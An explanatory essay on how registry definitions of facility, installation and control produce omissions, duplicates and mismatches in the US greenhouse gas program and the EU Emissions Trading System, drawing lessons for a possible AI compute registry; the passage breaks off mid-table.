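# How definitions of facility, installation and control cause errors in registries, and what this means for an AI compute registry

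## How a registry decides what counts as one entry

A registry is an official list to which people or firms must send information in a fixed form. Land registries record plots and their owners, company registries record businesses and their directors, and pollution registries record how much each plant emits. Whoever drafts a registry must decide what counts as one entry. This is easy for a person or a car but harder for a factory, which may have several buildings, two owners, a tenant, and a boiler house that also heats the plant next door. If the definitions allow more than one answer, or differ between registries, the entries can mislead users even when every filer tells the truth. A government that wanted to register the large computers used for artificial intelligence would face the same problem.

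Statisticians call a version of this the unit problem. Smith (2015) explains in *An application of weighting approaches to assess the sensitivity of business survey estimates* that a business has no consistent, natural unit. Tax offices and other administrations create units for their own purposes, and these are often hard to relate to one another. In the preface to *The Unit Problem and Other Current Topics in Business Survey Methodology* (2018), Lorenc, Smith and colleagues admit that their profession set the problem aside for decades because it believed proper regulation would solve it. A 1993 European law defines eight types of statistical unit (Eurostat, *Glossary:Statistical unit*, 2021), but Lorenc and colleagues report that twenty-five years later, member states had failed to agree on a better definition of "enterprise" and were still putting the original one into practice.

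### Three registries and a possible fourth

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program collects yearly figures from large emitters and from suppliers of fuels and industrial gases. Congress created it through a spending act for fiscal year 2008, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it. Most industries on the original list began with their 2010 emissions and the rest with 2011, according to EPA's *General Provisions* (2018). More than 8,000 emitters and suppliers in 47 source categories, or types of industrial activity, have filed, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). The usual reporting unit is the facility, which is roughly emitting property on adjoining land under common ownership or control. A common reporting threshold is 25,000 metric tons a year of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by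 its warming effect. The program's future is in doubt. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the 47 categories, all but petroleum and natural gas, where Congress mandated reporting in 2022, according to E&E News in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. EPA also proposed to suspend reporting until 2034 for the petroleum and natural gas segments it would keep. In February 2026 the agency moved the deadline for 2025 figures to 30 October and left the rest of the proposal to later rules.

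The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, is a carbon market that relies on a registry. The operator of each covered installation (broadly, a stationary technical unit that carries out a listed activity) needs a permit, reports verified emissions every year and hands over one allowance for each tonne emitted. Airlines and shipping companies take part under separate definitions. The definition of an installation affects operators' finances in a way that the US program's definition does not, because operators owe no allowances for equipment outside the system.

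The UK register of people with significant control (PSCs) records the people who control companies. A list of shareholders may not name them, because shareholders can be other companies. Most UK companies have had to report their PSCs since 6 April 2016. *Register of People with Significant Control* (2025), which is UK government guidance, sets out five conditions that make someone a PSC. The best known is holding more than 25 percent of the shares; others concern votes, the power to appoint directors, and less formal influence. Most companies kept their own registers until 17 November 2025. Since 18 November, Companies House, the national registrar, has kept a PSC register for each company, and PSCs must now verify their identity. Companies listed on the main stock markets do not file, because other rules already make their large shareholders public.

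An AI compute registry would list concentrations of computing hardware. An entry might give the number and type of AI chips, their location, the network that links them, their power supply, their owner, the firm that runs them, and perhaps the customers who rent the largest blocks. Hardware is attractive to register because it is bulky and draws a lot of electricity, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. A government might want the list to know where someone could train a very capable model, to check that exported chips stayed with the declared buyer, to reach the right operator in an emergency, or to plan the grid. These purposes call for different reporting units. A grid planner needs to know about the site behind one electricity connection. An export official needs to follow chips from holder to holder, and an official watching for large training runs needs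 to see all the hardware that can work together on one computation, even if it is split between two towns.

### The five choices

Every entry in a registry depends on five choices, which the drafters may have made without noticing: the reporting unit, the boundary, the aggregation rule, the threshold and the responsible person. EPA's worked cases show how most of these choices apply to real kinds of plant.

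A registry gives each reporting unit one entry. In the US program, the unit is normally a facility, but natural gas distributors file by state and certain importers file as whole corporations. The unit's boundary determines which land, equipment, activities or interests belong to it. In one EPA example, a university emits 24,000 tons from a cogeneration plant, which produces heat and power together, and 2,000 tons from its vehicles. The university does not file because vehicle emissions do not count toward the 25,000-ton threshold.

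An aggregation rule determines which parts the filer adds together before comparing the total with the threshold. A poultry plant in the same set of cases emits 15,000 tons from a gas boiler, 10,000 from a biomass boiler and 9,000 from wastewater treatment, for a total of 34,000. EPA excludes the biomass emissions, so the plant counts as emitting 24,000 tons, which is below the program's threshold.

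The drafters of a threshold have to choose what it measures as well as its value. For municipal landfills, EPA applies its 25,000-ton threshold to the methane a landfill generates. A landfill must therefore report even if it generates the equivalent of 40,000 tons, burns three quarters of it and emits only 10,000.

Finally, a registry decides who is responsible for the entry. In the US, a facility's owner or operator appoints a representative, who signs the report under penalty of law, and the report also lists the highest US parent company. In the UK, a company must look for its people with significant control (PSCs), and a PSC who has heard nothing from the company must come forward.

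### Three buildings of size 4

Whether the same buildings appear in a registry can depend on who owns them and where the boundary lies, even if everyone reports truthfully. For example, three identical buildings might stand side by side, each of size 4 (in megawatts, thousands of tons or thousands of chips), under a rule that any reporting unit of size 10 or more must file. If one owner holds all three and the boundary takes in the whole plot, the sizes add up to 12 and the registry has one entry of 12. If each building has a different owner and the rule adds together only property in common ownership, each owner has 4 and nobody files. Nobody files either if one owner holds all three but each building has its own boundary.

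*A Unit-Error Theory for Register-Based Household Statistics* (Zhang, 2011) sets out the simple mathematics behind this example, though it was developed for building a list of households from a list of persons. Zhang calls the indivisible pieces base units and the things a statistician wants to count target units. An allocation matrix *A* records the grouping, with a 1 in row *j* and column *i* if base unit *i* belongs to target unit *j*, and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying *A* by the list of base unit sizes *y* gives the total for each target unit. If all three buildings form one target unit, the top row of *A* is (1, 1, 1), the other rows are zeros, and *Ay* = (12, 0, 0). If each building is its own target unit, *Ay* = (4, 4, 4). There are also three ways to pair two buildings and leave the third alone, so three base units allow five groupings in total.

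| Grouping | Unit totals | Filed at threshold 10 | Filed at threshold 8 | Filed at threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together (1 way) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A pair and a single (3 ways) | 8 and 4 | nothing | 8 | 8 and 4 |
| All separate (1 way) | 4, 4 and 4 | nothing | nothing | 4, 4 and 4 |

At a threshold of 10, four of the five groupings leave the registry empty. At a threshold of 4, the registry records a total of 12 under all five, and only the number of entries and their average size change. The harm from a poor grouping therefore depends on how close the threshold is to the size of the pieces. A low threshold protects the total but brings in many more filers, and the count of a country's large sites can still be one, two or three, depending on the grouping.

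Real firms that do the same business can be divided into different numbers of companies. Statistics Sweden's *Profiling of statistical units* describes two manufacturers that have the same staff, turnover and materials and are indistinguishable in the market. Group X is a single company, while Group Y is five, including one that makes the goods, one that employs the staff, one that owns the building and one that sells abroad. The two groups should look alike in the statistics, but they don't until someone at the agency studies Group Y's structure and works out which companies belong together.

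### Kinds of definitional error

A definitional error is an omission, duplicate or mismatch that arises even though every filer tells the truth. The three buildings show omission most directly. If the purpose was to find every concentration of 10 or more, the empty registry has missed one. Omissions can also result from the choice of who files. *Linking Administrative Data* (2017) gives the example of health records that come only from private insurers, which leave out patients without private insurance even if every record is accurate.

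Double counting is the opposite error. Suppose a landlord owns the three buildings, a tenant runs them, and the rule requires both to file. The registry then has two entries of 12, and a reader who adds them gets 24. *Linking Administrative Data* describes duplicates as hard to detect, which makes sense when two filers can honestly use different names for the same place. Careless readers of the US program's data can make a similar mistake. Fuel producers report the emissions that would result from burning all the fuel they supply, and a factory that burns the fuel reports its own emissions. Both reports are correct, but adding them counts the same carbon twice.

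When a registry wrongly merges or splits entries, it assigns correctly recorded components to the wrong units. In Zhang's illustration, three people share an address. Knut and Lena live together and Ole lives alone, but the register pairs Lena with Ole and lists Knut by himself. The register has the correct number of households of each size, so a check on totals would not find the error, but the household incomes are wrong. Faulty dwelling numbers caused this error, and better data would fix it. Businesses pose a more troubling problem for registry designers. Zhang notes that an agency may know every legal unit in a corporate group and still have no given answer to how many enterprises the group contains.

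An entry can also be the right size but name the wrong organisation. In the Swedish Group Y, one company formally employs the staff, but they work in the others, so a table of employment by company assigns the workforce to a company that produces nothing. Similarly, an entry for the three buildings could name the landlord when an inspector needs the tenant. Joining two registries creates more opportunities for this error because their units may not match. *Editing of errors associated with linking economic data sets to a population frame* points out that economic data sets use different types of unit and that the relations between those types can themselves be wrong.

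The remaining kind of error appears only over time. If the regulator redraws the boundary from the building to the plot, the registry goes from 0 to 12 even if nothing was built that year. EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting* lists several such changes, including new source categories from reporting year 2025 and new warming factors for existing reporters from 2024. The factor for methane rose from 25 to 28, so a plant that leaks 900 tons of methane a year went from 22,500 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent to 25,200 and crossed the usual threshold without leaking any more. Revised methods for oil and gas took effect mostly in 2025, and forecasts of their effect on reported methane vary widely. *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (Santarsiero and Braun, 2026) quotes one industry consultant who expected some companies' figures to rise four to ten times and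 another who put the increase at roughly 16 percent. Both consultants had clients with an interest in the matter. But the gas producer EQT named the revised rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025, and an outsider with only the totals could not tell how much of the rise came from the rule rather than from higher emissions.

### Honest blanks, unclear rules and avoidable rules

False filings and missing filings can leave a registry looking the same. An owner who declares a building of size 4 as size 3 has filed falsely. An owner who holds all three buildings inside one boundary and doesn't report them has failed to file. Inspections and penalties are the remedy for both, and UK law makes it a crime for a person with significant control (PSC) to fail to disclose that control without a reasonable excuse. More inspectors would not help when three separate owners each have a building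 of size 4, because those owners have broken no rule.

It helps if a registry can at least distinguish having nothing to report from failing to report. The UK government's guidance gives the example of Company Z, whose shareholders all hold too little to count as people with significant control. Company Z must report that it has none, so anyone searching the register can see that it considered the question. The owners of the three small buildings file no such statement, so the registry cannot distinguish their sites from vacant land or from sites whose owners ignored the law.

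Definitional errors have two different causes. One is ambiguity, where honest people read the same rule differently. Suppose the rule combines "adjoining" buildings, and a public footpath runs between the second and the third. One owner decides that the footpath makes no difference and files 12. Another, with an identical plot, decides that the footpath separates the buildings, gets totals of 8 and 4, and files nothing. The other cause is avoidability, where everyone reads the rule the same way and can arrange their affairs around it. If the rule combines only buildings with the same legal owner, a company can move the third building into a new subsidiary, get the same totals of 8 and 4, and file nothing.

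The remedies for ambiguity and avoidance differ and partly conflict. Worked examples like those EPA publishes reduce ambiguity, but a firm that wants to avoid the rule can use them as a guide. Widening the aggregation rule from the same legal owner to common control works better against avoidance, because a firm then gains nothing by setting up a subsidiary. But "control" is a vaguer word than "owner", so this change brings back some of the ambiguity. UK law combines numerical tests for shares and votes with a general test of "significant influence or control", a phrase that needed its own statutory guidance. To guard against brief dips in emissions, the US program lets a facility that has started reporting stop only after five consecutive years below 25,000 tons or three below 15,000, unless it shuts down the operations concerned.

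A regulator who has only the filings cannot distinguish the owner with the footpath from the owner with the subsidiary. The regulator would also need a record of what each owner held the year before, and a registry has no such record for owners who were never in it.

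## Facility and source category in the US greenhouse gas program

Two definitions determine most of what goes into EPA's greenhouse gas registry. "Facility" sets the property boundary, and "source category" identifies which activities within it count. An owner has to apply both to know whether it must file. A plant can drop out of the registry under either definition even if its emissions have not changed since the previous year.

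### The line around a facility

Federal regulation 40 CFR 98.6, reproduced in EPA's *Section 98.6 of Subpart A*, defines a facility in one sentence and adds a second for the armed forces. The definition begins with a list of physical things: property, plants, buildings, structures, sources and stationary equipment. The list does not include companies, so one company can have many facilities.

The next clause requires everything in the facility to stand on "one or more contiguous or adjacent properties in actual physical contact", or on properties separated only by a public road or other public right-of-way. "Adjacent" can mean nearby in everyday English, but the words about physical contact exclude that reading here. A public footpath like the one between the imaginary buildings of size 4 would not split a US facility, because it is a public right-of-way. A neighbor's field would split it,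 and so would a public road with a strip of the neighbor's field beside it, because the road must be the only thing in between.

Facility boundaries depend on whether the properties touch, not on how far apart the equipment is. Two boilers at opposite ends of a ten-mile estate belong to one facility, but two boilers fifty yards apart belong to separate facilities if someone else's yard lies between them, even if the same firm owns both boilers.

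Most of the trouble comes from the requirement that the property be "under common ownership or common control". Either is enough, so two adjoining plants count as a single facility if one firm owns both, even if a contractor runs one of them, or if a firm runs its own plant and also controls the one next door. But the clause sets no percentage for ownership and no test for control, a term long disputed in US air permitting. If a steelmaker owns its mill outright and half of the power plant next to it, a lawyer could argue that the two plants are one facility or that they are separate.

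The definition also requires that the property "emits or may emit any greenhouse gas". Almost any building with a gas boiler meets that condition. Being a facility does not by itself create a duty to report, and size matters only later, when the reporting thresholds apply.

Only operators of military bases may divide a site into several facilities according to "distinct and independent functional groupings". Suppose a base has an airfield that emits 12,000 tons a year, a repair depot that emits 9,000 and a hospital that emits 8,000, all from burning fuel. The operator must report these emissions if it treats the base as one facility emitting 29,000 tons, but not if it treats the three operations as separate facilities. Either choice is lawful. A civilian owner with the same three operations on the same land would have to add up their emissions and report them.

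### EPA's answers to hard cases

EPA's published answers to filers' questions show how it interprets its definition of a facility. In *Can you please describe what constitutes a facility*, EPA treats a hospital's four buildings as one facility if they stand on contiguous or adjacent properties under common ownership or control. The buildings do not need to be connected by a walkway, tunnel or pipeline. A university campus is one facility for the same reason, and it includes any other university buildings on adjacent property. A university laboratory across town is a separate facility.

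The same answer covers a business park. Tenant A makes hydrogen in one building and burns fuel in two others, while Tenant B makes titanium dioxide, a white pigment, in a fourth. EPA treats the park as two facilities because the tenants share no ownership or operation of their process units. That result is sensible, but it depends on a particular reading of the definition. The definition's list of physical things includes both "property" and "building", so if one landlord owns the whole park, all four buildings are under common ownership. EPA avoids counting the park as one facility by considering only who owns or operates the equipment that emits.

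Two further answers apply the ownership clause to plants that depend on each other. Rotting waste in a landfill gives off methane, and some landfills pipe it to a generating plant next door. According to *What is the definition of a facility as it relates to landfills*, the two are separate facilities if one entity owns and operates the landfill and a completely separate one owns and operates the generating equipment, even though the generating plant depends on the landfill for its landfill gas. *What is the definition of facility as it relates to mines* (2012) treats an underground coal mine and a plant that turns the mine's methane into energy the same way, but adds the condition that "neither controls the other". The landfill answer omits this condition, but EPA presumably meant it to apply there too, since the regulation treats common control as enough to make two plants one facility.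 A landfill company with a long contract that lets it direct the generating plant could therefore be misled if it read only the landfill answer.

All of these answers cover simple cases, in which the owner of each piece also runs it and has no ties to the other party. None covers joint ventures, leases or operating contracts, which are harder.

### Which activities count

After the owner sets the facility's boundary, the source categories determine which emissions inside it the program covers. EPA's *Glossary of Terms* collects the category definitions. Some are based on a product (glass, lead, nitric acid), some on a process, and some on a particular machine. For example, the cement category consists of kilns, and the aluminum category covers smelting by one named process but excludes experimental cells.

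Section 98.2 of the regulation turns these categories into a test, which an owner can apply in order.

1. Does the facility contain an activity that must always report? Cement, aluminum, ammonia, nitric acid, lime, titanium dioxide, petrochemicals and oil refining are among them. If so, the facility files however little it emits, and its report covers its fuel combustion and other listed activities too.
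2. If not, does it contain an activity that reports only above a threshold, such as making glass, hydrogen, lead, paper or steel? The owner then adds the emissions from those activities to the emissions from stationary fuel combustion and from certain uses of carbonate minerals. At 25,000 tons a year of carbon dioxide equivalent, the facility files.
3. If it contains neither, does it burn enough fuel? A hospital or an office campus gets this far. It files if its combustion units emit 25,000 tons or more between them and have a combined maximum heat input of at least 30 million British thermal units an hour, or about 9 megawatts.

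Some arithmetic explains the figure of 30 million. Equipment of that size running at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of a year takes in about 263 billion British thermal units. Burning coal to supply that heat releases roughly 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide, and burning natural gas releases about 14,000. An owner whose boilers are smaller than this can usually stop after checking their capacity, without measuring any fuel.

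The combustion total includes every boiler, heater, engine, turbine and incinerator inside the facility boundary, so a campus with thirty small boilers can meet the threshold even if no single boiler would. The total compared with the threshold excludes carbon dioxide from burning biomass, as EPA's poultry plant example shows.

The combustion category also excludes portable equipment, emergency generators (which would cover most backup generators at a data center), irrigation pumps on farms and, in most cases, flares. Owners do not have to count pilot lights either. Most of these exclusions spare owners from reporting small emissions. Because an owner can choose to use portable equipment, section 98.6 withdraws that exclusion if the equipment sits on a foundation, or if it "or a replacement" stays in the same location for more than twelve consecutive months. The replacement wording is meant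 to stop an owner from keeping the exclusion by swapping one rented boiler for another every eleven months.

Suppose a glassworks emits 14,000 tons from its raw materials, 9,000 from burning fuel in permanent equipment, and 3,000 from a rented boiler on skids. While the boiler counts as portable, the total is 23,000 tons and the works files nothing. If the boiler stays at one location past the twelve months, the total is 26,000 and the works has to report. When a Hawaiian sugar company asked EPA to define "location", the agency replied in its published response to public comments, *Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* (2009), that the definition was already clear enough. But it is not obvious from the definition whether a boiler that moves from one end of a large plant to the other has changed location.

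A plant's category can also depend on who owns it. Many oil refineries have a hydrogen plant on their land. If the refinery's owner owns or directly controls the hydrogen plant, EPA counts it as part of the refinery category. If a gas company owns it and sells the hydrogen, it belongs to the hydrogen category and is a separate facility, even though it is on the refinery's land. Refineries must report however much they emit, but hydrogen plants report only if they emit at least 25,000 tons. So a hydrogen plant that emits 20,000 tons appears in the registry if the refinery's owner owns it, but the same plant may be missing if a gas company owns it.

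Some chemical plants can make methanol, hydrogen and ammonia from the same gas, so their category can change with the year's product mix. Under the glossary's definitions, such a plant is a petrochemical plant if its largest product by mass is methanol, a hydrogen plant if it is hydrogen, and an ammonia plant if it is ammonia. A plant that emits 20,000 tons every year would fall below the threshold in a year of mostly hydrogen but would have to file in a year of mostly ammonia. Anyone adding up emissions by category would correctly see ammonia emissions rise, but might wrongly conclude that somebody had built a new plant.

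EPA uses separate definitions for suppliers of fuels and industrial gases, and it tried to avoid duplicate reports from the start. It told commenters that it meant to cover the firms that first put a fuel or gas into commerce, not the distributors further down the chain. Otherwise a refiner, a wholesaler and a chain of filling stations could all report the same gallon of gasoline.

### One landfill, two owners

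The landfill case, given here with invented tonnages, involves both definitions. A landfill company burns natural gas to evaporate the dirty water that drains out of the waste, emitting 15,000 tons a year. Next door, a generating plant runs on landfill gas topped up with natural gas. The carbon dioxide from the landfill gas does not count toward the threshold, but the natural gas adds 12,000 tons that do. The equipment is big enough to pass the heat input test.

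The trigger for municipal landfills is the methane that the waste generates, so the result depends on whether that methane reaches 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Methane generated by the waste | One owner for both | Separate owners |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 tons | One report, covering the landfill and all 27,000 tons from fuel | One report, from the landfill, with 15,000 tons from fuel |
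| 20,000 tons | One report, covering the 27,000 tons from fuel | No report |

The landfill emits 40,000 tons, so it must report regardless of who owns the generating plant. If the same company owns both, the landfill's report includes the plant's 12,000 tons. If the owners differ, the plant counts as a separate facility, and its emissions are left out of the registry because 12,000 tons is too little to require a report.

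At 20,000 tons, the landfill's methane no longer triggers a report, and only emissions from burning fuel can. If a single owner is responsible for both sources of combustion emissions, it adds 15,000 tons to 12,000 and must report because the total of 27,000 is above the threshold. Its report covers only combustion, so the registry still has no data on the methane. If the two sources have different owners, each total is below the threshold and neither owner has to report.

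Separate ownership can also increase the number of facilities counted. If the generating plant's fuel emissions were 26,000 tons and the waste generated 40,000, a single owner would file one report but separate owners would file two, so a reader counting entries would find twice as many facilities at the same site.

A landfill company that wanted to stay out of the registry could therefore sell the generating plant to an unrelated firm. Moving it into a subsidiary would probably not work, because the parent and subsidiary would still be under common control.

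### The alternatives EPA turned down

Firms raised many of these problems before the program began. EPA proposed the rule in April 2009 and received comments in writing and at two public hearings. That September, it published the comments on its definitions, with its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

National Grid, a holding company for several energy businesses, objected that it might have to combine gas storage with electricity generation merely because they were next to each other. It wanted an exception for facilities that were physically distinct, made different kinds of products and belonged to separate companies. EPA considered "physically distinct" and "different products" too vague, and thought they conflicted with the basic idea that adjoining property under one owner should count as one facility. National Grid's companies would get separate entries only if they had no common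 ownership or control, and they presumably have both through the holding company.

The Hawaiian sugar company argued that if it had a processing plant large enough to report and a farm next to it, the farm's pumps would be included in the report, even though EPA had said it wanted to leave out small emitters and most of agriculture. The company asked why only the military could split its property by function. It proposed combining properties into one facility only if they belonged to the same major industrial group, as EPA's main air permitting program does, so that farming and food manufacturing would remain separate.

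EPA refused to make an exception based on industry codes because it thought they could split up processes that belonged together and let large emitters avoid reporting. It also wanted a more inclusive definition than the permitting program's, which served a different purpose. But it gave the company most of what it needed by removing irrigation pumps from the combustion category. The facility boundary stayed the same, and the pumps no longer counted. This seems the better fix because it affects only pumps, whereas an exception based on industry codes would have given every site with mixed activities a way to divide itself into separate facilities.

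The Can Manufacturers Institute wanted sources with separate air permits to count as separate, even on one owner's land. EPA referred the institute to its answer to the sugar company. The Nebraska Farm Bureau instead asked EPA to keep the definition, so that livestock operations far apart would not become one facility just because they had the same owner.

David Newsad of Hoefler Consulting Group made the most far-reaching criticism. He pointed out that EPA had needed more than thirty years of guidance to settle similar questions in an air permitting program, and that people still applied that program inconsistently. He listed arrangements that the new definition did not settle, such as a support plant on shared land under different management, or one that several firms own in unequal parts. He warned that without clearer wording, firms would reach different conclusions about similar sites,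 the inconsistencies could take years to find, and policymakers might rely on the data in the meantime.

In its reply, EPA did not take a position on complex relations between owners and operators. It said they could decide among themselves who had the relevant ownership and control, and then appoint a designated representative to answer for the facility. EPA also said it would make its own interpretations for this rule and would not be bound by precedents from other programs.

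This arrangement works well for finding someone to sign the form, because a joint venture with four partners knows its own contracts better than EPA does. But ownership and control also determine where the facility ends, so the arrangement leaves filers to interpret the boundary of their own entry. Two joint ventures with identical contracts could reach different answers in good faith. EPA's reasons also contain a small slip about ownership and control. The regulation refers to common ownership *or* common control, but the agency told the sugar company that firms must report sources for which they have "ownership and operational control". A plant with one owner and an outside operator would be treated differently under the two phrases. When EPA gave the coal mine answer in 2012, three years after Newsad's letter, it was still working through such arrangements case by case.

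### Why oil and gas wells need a different facility

EPA left oil and gas production out of the 2009 rule and added it a year later with a special definition of facility. The normal definition would have been almost useless because wells stand on small cleared areas called pads, which are scattered over land that mostly belongs to other people. The pads rarely touch, and few of them emit much.

For onshore production, section 98.238 of the regulation therefore drops the requirement that properties touch. A facility is all the production equipment on or associated with well pads that one owner or operator has in a single hydrocarbon basin. The regulation takes its basins from a petroleum geologists' map of geological provinces, which follows county lines. The Permian Basin, for example, covers much of west Texas and part of New Mexico, and a company with two thousand wells there has one facility.

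An operator might have 100 wells in a basin, four to a pad, each emitting 400 tons. If each pad were a facility, its 1,600 tons would fall below the reporting threshold, and none of the operator's emissions would appear in the registry. With the basin as the facility, all 40,000 tons appear in a single entry, but readers cannot tell from it which pad leaks.

A unit wider than the basin would cover more emissions. An operator with 15,000 tons in each of three basins reports nothing under the basin rule, but would report 45,000 tons if the unit were the whole company. The basin rule's national coverage depends on how operators spread their production, because the rule includes operators with many wells in one basin but misses those with a few wells in each of several.

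EPA also counts different equipment on a well pad. It includes portable equipment that does not move under its own power, and its examples include drilling and well completion gear. It also includes leased, rented and contracted equipment. Both choices suit an industry in which a contractor's rig spends a few weeks on one pad and then moves to the next. Under the ordinary exclusion of portable equipment, such a rig might never count anywhere. Including contracted equipment also closes the gap found in the landfill case, because an operator cannot shrink its facility by renting compressors.

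Offshore, a facility is a platform plus any secondary platforms connected to it by walkways. A gas processing plant belongs to the source category at any size if it separates its liquids into individual products. Otherwise, it belongs only if it handles at least 25 million cubic feet a day. The definition therefore contains a second threshold, which a reader looking only for the 25,000-ton figure would miss.

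The program's coverage has also grown. It originally excluded gathering lines and boosting stations, which carry gas from wells to processing plants, and added them later. The glossary still has text from both stages. Its entry for transmission compressors describes gathering lines as "currently not covered", but a full definition of the gathering segment appears two entries later. A company's total may have jumped when the segment was added because EPA started counting pipes that were already there.

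### What happens when wells change hands

Oil and gas companies often buy and sell wells, and under the basin rule each sale changes the boundaries of two facilities. Suppose the operator with 40,000 tons sells half its wells to another company in the same basin. The wells themselves don't change. The seller drops to 20,000 tons but, under the program's exit rule, normally has to keep filing until it has spent five years below the threshold. The effect on the registry depends on how much the buyer already emitted in the basin. The table applies only the ordinary threshold and this exit rule, without any special provision for sales.

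| Buyer's emissions in the basin before the sale | True total for both | In the registry before the sale | Just after the sale | After the seller stops filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 | 50,000 |

The same sale can halve the recorded total, raise it by a quarter or leave it unchanged. Another 20,000 tons can drop out of the total when the seller reaches its fifth year below the threshold, by which time nobody is likely to connect the drop with the sale. A provision that transferred the seller's reporting duty to the buyer would prevent the total from halving. But a reader following the seller's entry over time would still see its figure fall by half without any reduction in emissions.

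Researchers can avoid some of these errors by tracking individual wells. They would need a list of which wells belonged to which facility in each year, and would have to add together the figures reported by the buyers and sellers of wells. The total would still leave out operators below the reporting threshold, because they have no entries.

### The program at the end of 2026

The program still exists, but in October 2026 EPA was still considering comments on its proposal to end most of it. EPA had reviewed the program under a presidential order on deregulation and concluded that no statute required it to collect greenhouse gas data from sectors other than petroleum and natural gas, according to its fact sheet on the proposal, *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025). Under the proposal, 2024 would be the last year of data for all other sectors.

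EPA also proposed to permanently end reporting for natural gas distribution, one of the ten segments in the petroleum and natural gas category. The suspension until 2034 would apply to the other nine.

On 8 October 2026, three weeks before the already extended deadline for 2025 reports, EPA issued another rule moving the deadline to 10 March 2027 (EPA, *GHGRP 2025 reporting deadline extended to March 10, 2027*, 2026). The agency wanted more time to consider comments on its proposal, so for now facilities must still report for 2025. The usual deadline for 2026 reports is only three weeks after the new one.

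If EPA adopts the suspension as proposed, the oil and gas series will have a gap from 2025 through 2033. Companies will keep buying and selling wells during those nine years. An operator that files again for 2034 will report whatever it then holds in the basin, and its entry may have little in common with the 2024 entry under the same name.

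## Installation in EU emissions trading

The boundary of an installation in the EU Emissions Trading System is based on machinery, whereas the boundary of a facility in the US program depends on land and ownership. EU officials look at what a piece of equipment does, how it connects to the equipment around it and who runs it. Where they set the boundary affects the operator's costs, because only emissions inside it need allowances.

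### The tests in Article 3(e)

The ETS Directive, the law behind the system, defines an installation in Article 3(e). EUR-Lex's *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) combines the original text with later amendments. An installation is "a stationary technical unit" where at least one activity listed in Annex I takes place, such as melting glass or burning fuel above a certain capacity. The word "stationary" excludes trucks and other mobile machines. The installation also includes any other activity that is directly associated with the listed one, has a technical connection with the activities on the site, and could affect emissions and pollution.

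At a glassworks, for example, the melting furnace carries out a listed activity. A crusher that feeds recycled glass into the furnace by conveyor belongs to the same installation, because it serves the furnace, the conveyor connects the two, and the share of recycled glass changes the emissions. A staff canteen with gas cookers on the same plot also emits carbon dioxide, but it would probably fall outside the installation because it plays no part in making glass. The emissions test rarely decides a case, because anything that burns fossil fuel passes it.

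Article 3(f) defines the operator as the person who operates or controls the installation. National law may extend this to someone who holds decisive economic power over how the installation technically functions. Neither test depends on ownership, so a firm that rents and runs a boiler is the operator, rather than the boiler's owner. The European Commission's *Guidance on allocation for mergers and splits* (2019) adds that each installation must have one operator. Article 3(e) has no such condition, so the guidance and the article can conflict when separate firms run two halves of one process.

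Under Article 6, a permit can cover a whole installation, part of one, or several that the same operator runs on the same site. Counting permits may therefore give the wrong number of installations in a country.

For plants that only burn fuel, the definition is partly circular. An installation is a place where someone carries out a listed activity, but burning fuel is a listed activity only in an installation whose units have a combined capacity above 20 megawatts (MW). Officials therefore have to decide which units belong to an installation before they know whether the law applies to any of them. For example, two 15 MW boilers exceed the threshold if officials count them as one installation, but not if they count them as two.

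### Coal stores, fences and private railways

The best-known boundary dispute concerned coal that the Dutch power company EPZ stored about 800 metres from its power station, across a public road, and moved to the boilers by conveyor belt. Stored coal slowly oxidizes and heats up, so some of it is lost before it reaches the boilers. The dispute over this lost coal reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as *Elektriciteits Produktiemaatschappij Zuid-Nederland EPZ NV v Bestuur van de Nederlandse Emissieautoriteit* (2016). According to the Climate Litigation Database, the Dutch Council of State asked whether the coal store was an "installation" and whether the lost coal counted as fuel "exported" from the installation, which operators may deduct when they calculate emissions.

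The Court held that the store was part of the power station's installation, so coal that oxidized there had not left the installation and EPZ could not deduct it. Suppose a power station buys a million tonnes of coal in a year, ends the year with the same stock it started with, and loses 4,000 tonnes to self-heating. Under the ruling, the operator reports emissions from the full million tonnes. If it could deduct the lost coal as exported, it would report about 10,000 tonnes less carbon dioxide. The ruling also matches the physical emissions, because coal gives off carbon dioxide when it oxidizes, whether or not it is in a boiler.

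A neighbor's field between the two properties would have made them separate facilities under the US definition, but under the EU definition the field makes no difference if the conveyor crosses it.

In its non-binding 2019 guidance, the European Commission drew general conclusions about what counts as a site. Neither a fence nor the operator's ownership of the land is decisive. A technical connection between two areas may indicate that they belong together, even over a long distance. Transporting material by truck, train or ship normally doesn't count as a technical connection. The Commission made an exception for private roads, railways and waterways, especially if the link was built only to join the two areas and the installation could not function without it.

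Two quarries and a kiln could count as one installation if a private railway joins them, but as three separate places if the same stone travels on the public network, even if the emissions are identical. The distinction is a reasonable test of whether a plant forms one technical system, but it lets a new transport contract change the installation's boundary.

The Commission was stricter about acquisitions. An operator that buys a distant plant cannot merge it with an existing plant into one installation if another firm used to run it independently and the two plants share no directly associated activities. By contrast, the US basin rule for oil and gas adds newly bought wells to the buyer's existing facility.

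### One chemical site, one entry or several

National authorities issue the permits, and the European Commission's *Data collection guidance* (2019) acknowledges that approaches to installation boundaries differ between member states. The Commission's *Guidance on Interpretation of Annex I of the EU ETS Directive* gives the example of a chemical site that may be one installation in one country and several in another. For that reason, it gives no guidance on the meaning of "operator" or "site". The Commission's later advice about fences and railways partly addresses this, but it wrote that advice for operators who wanted to merge installations.

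The choice changes only the number of entries if every part of a chemical site is large, but it can also change what the system covers if some parts are small. Suppose one operator runs three plants on a site that only burn fuel, with capacities of 25, 18 and 17 MW.

| How the authority divides the site | Entries in the registry | Capacity covered | Capacity outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| One installation | 1 | 60 MW | 0 |
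| The 25 MW plant alone, the other two together | 2 | 60 MW | 0 |
| Three installations | 1 | 25 MW | 35 MW |

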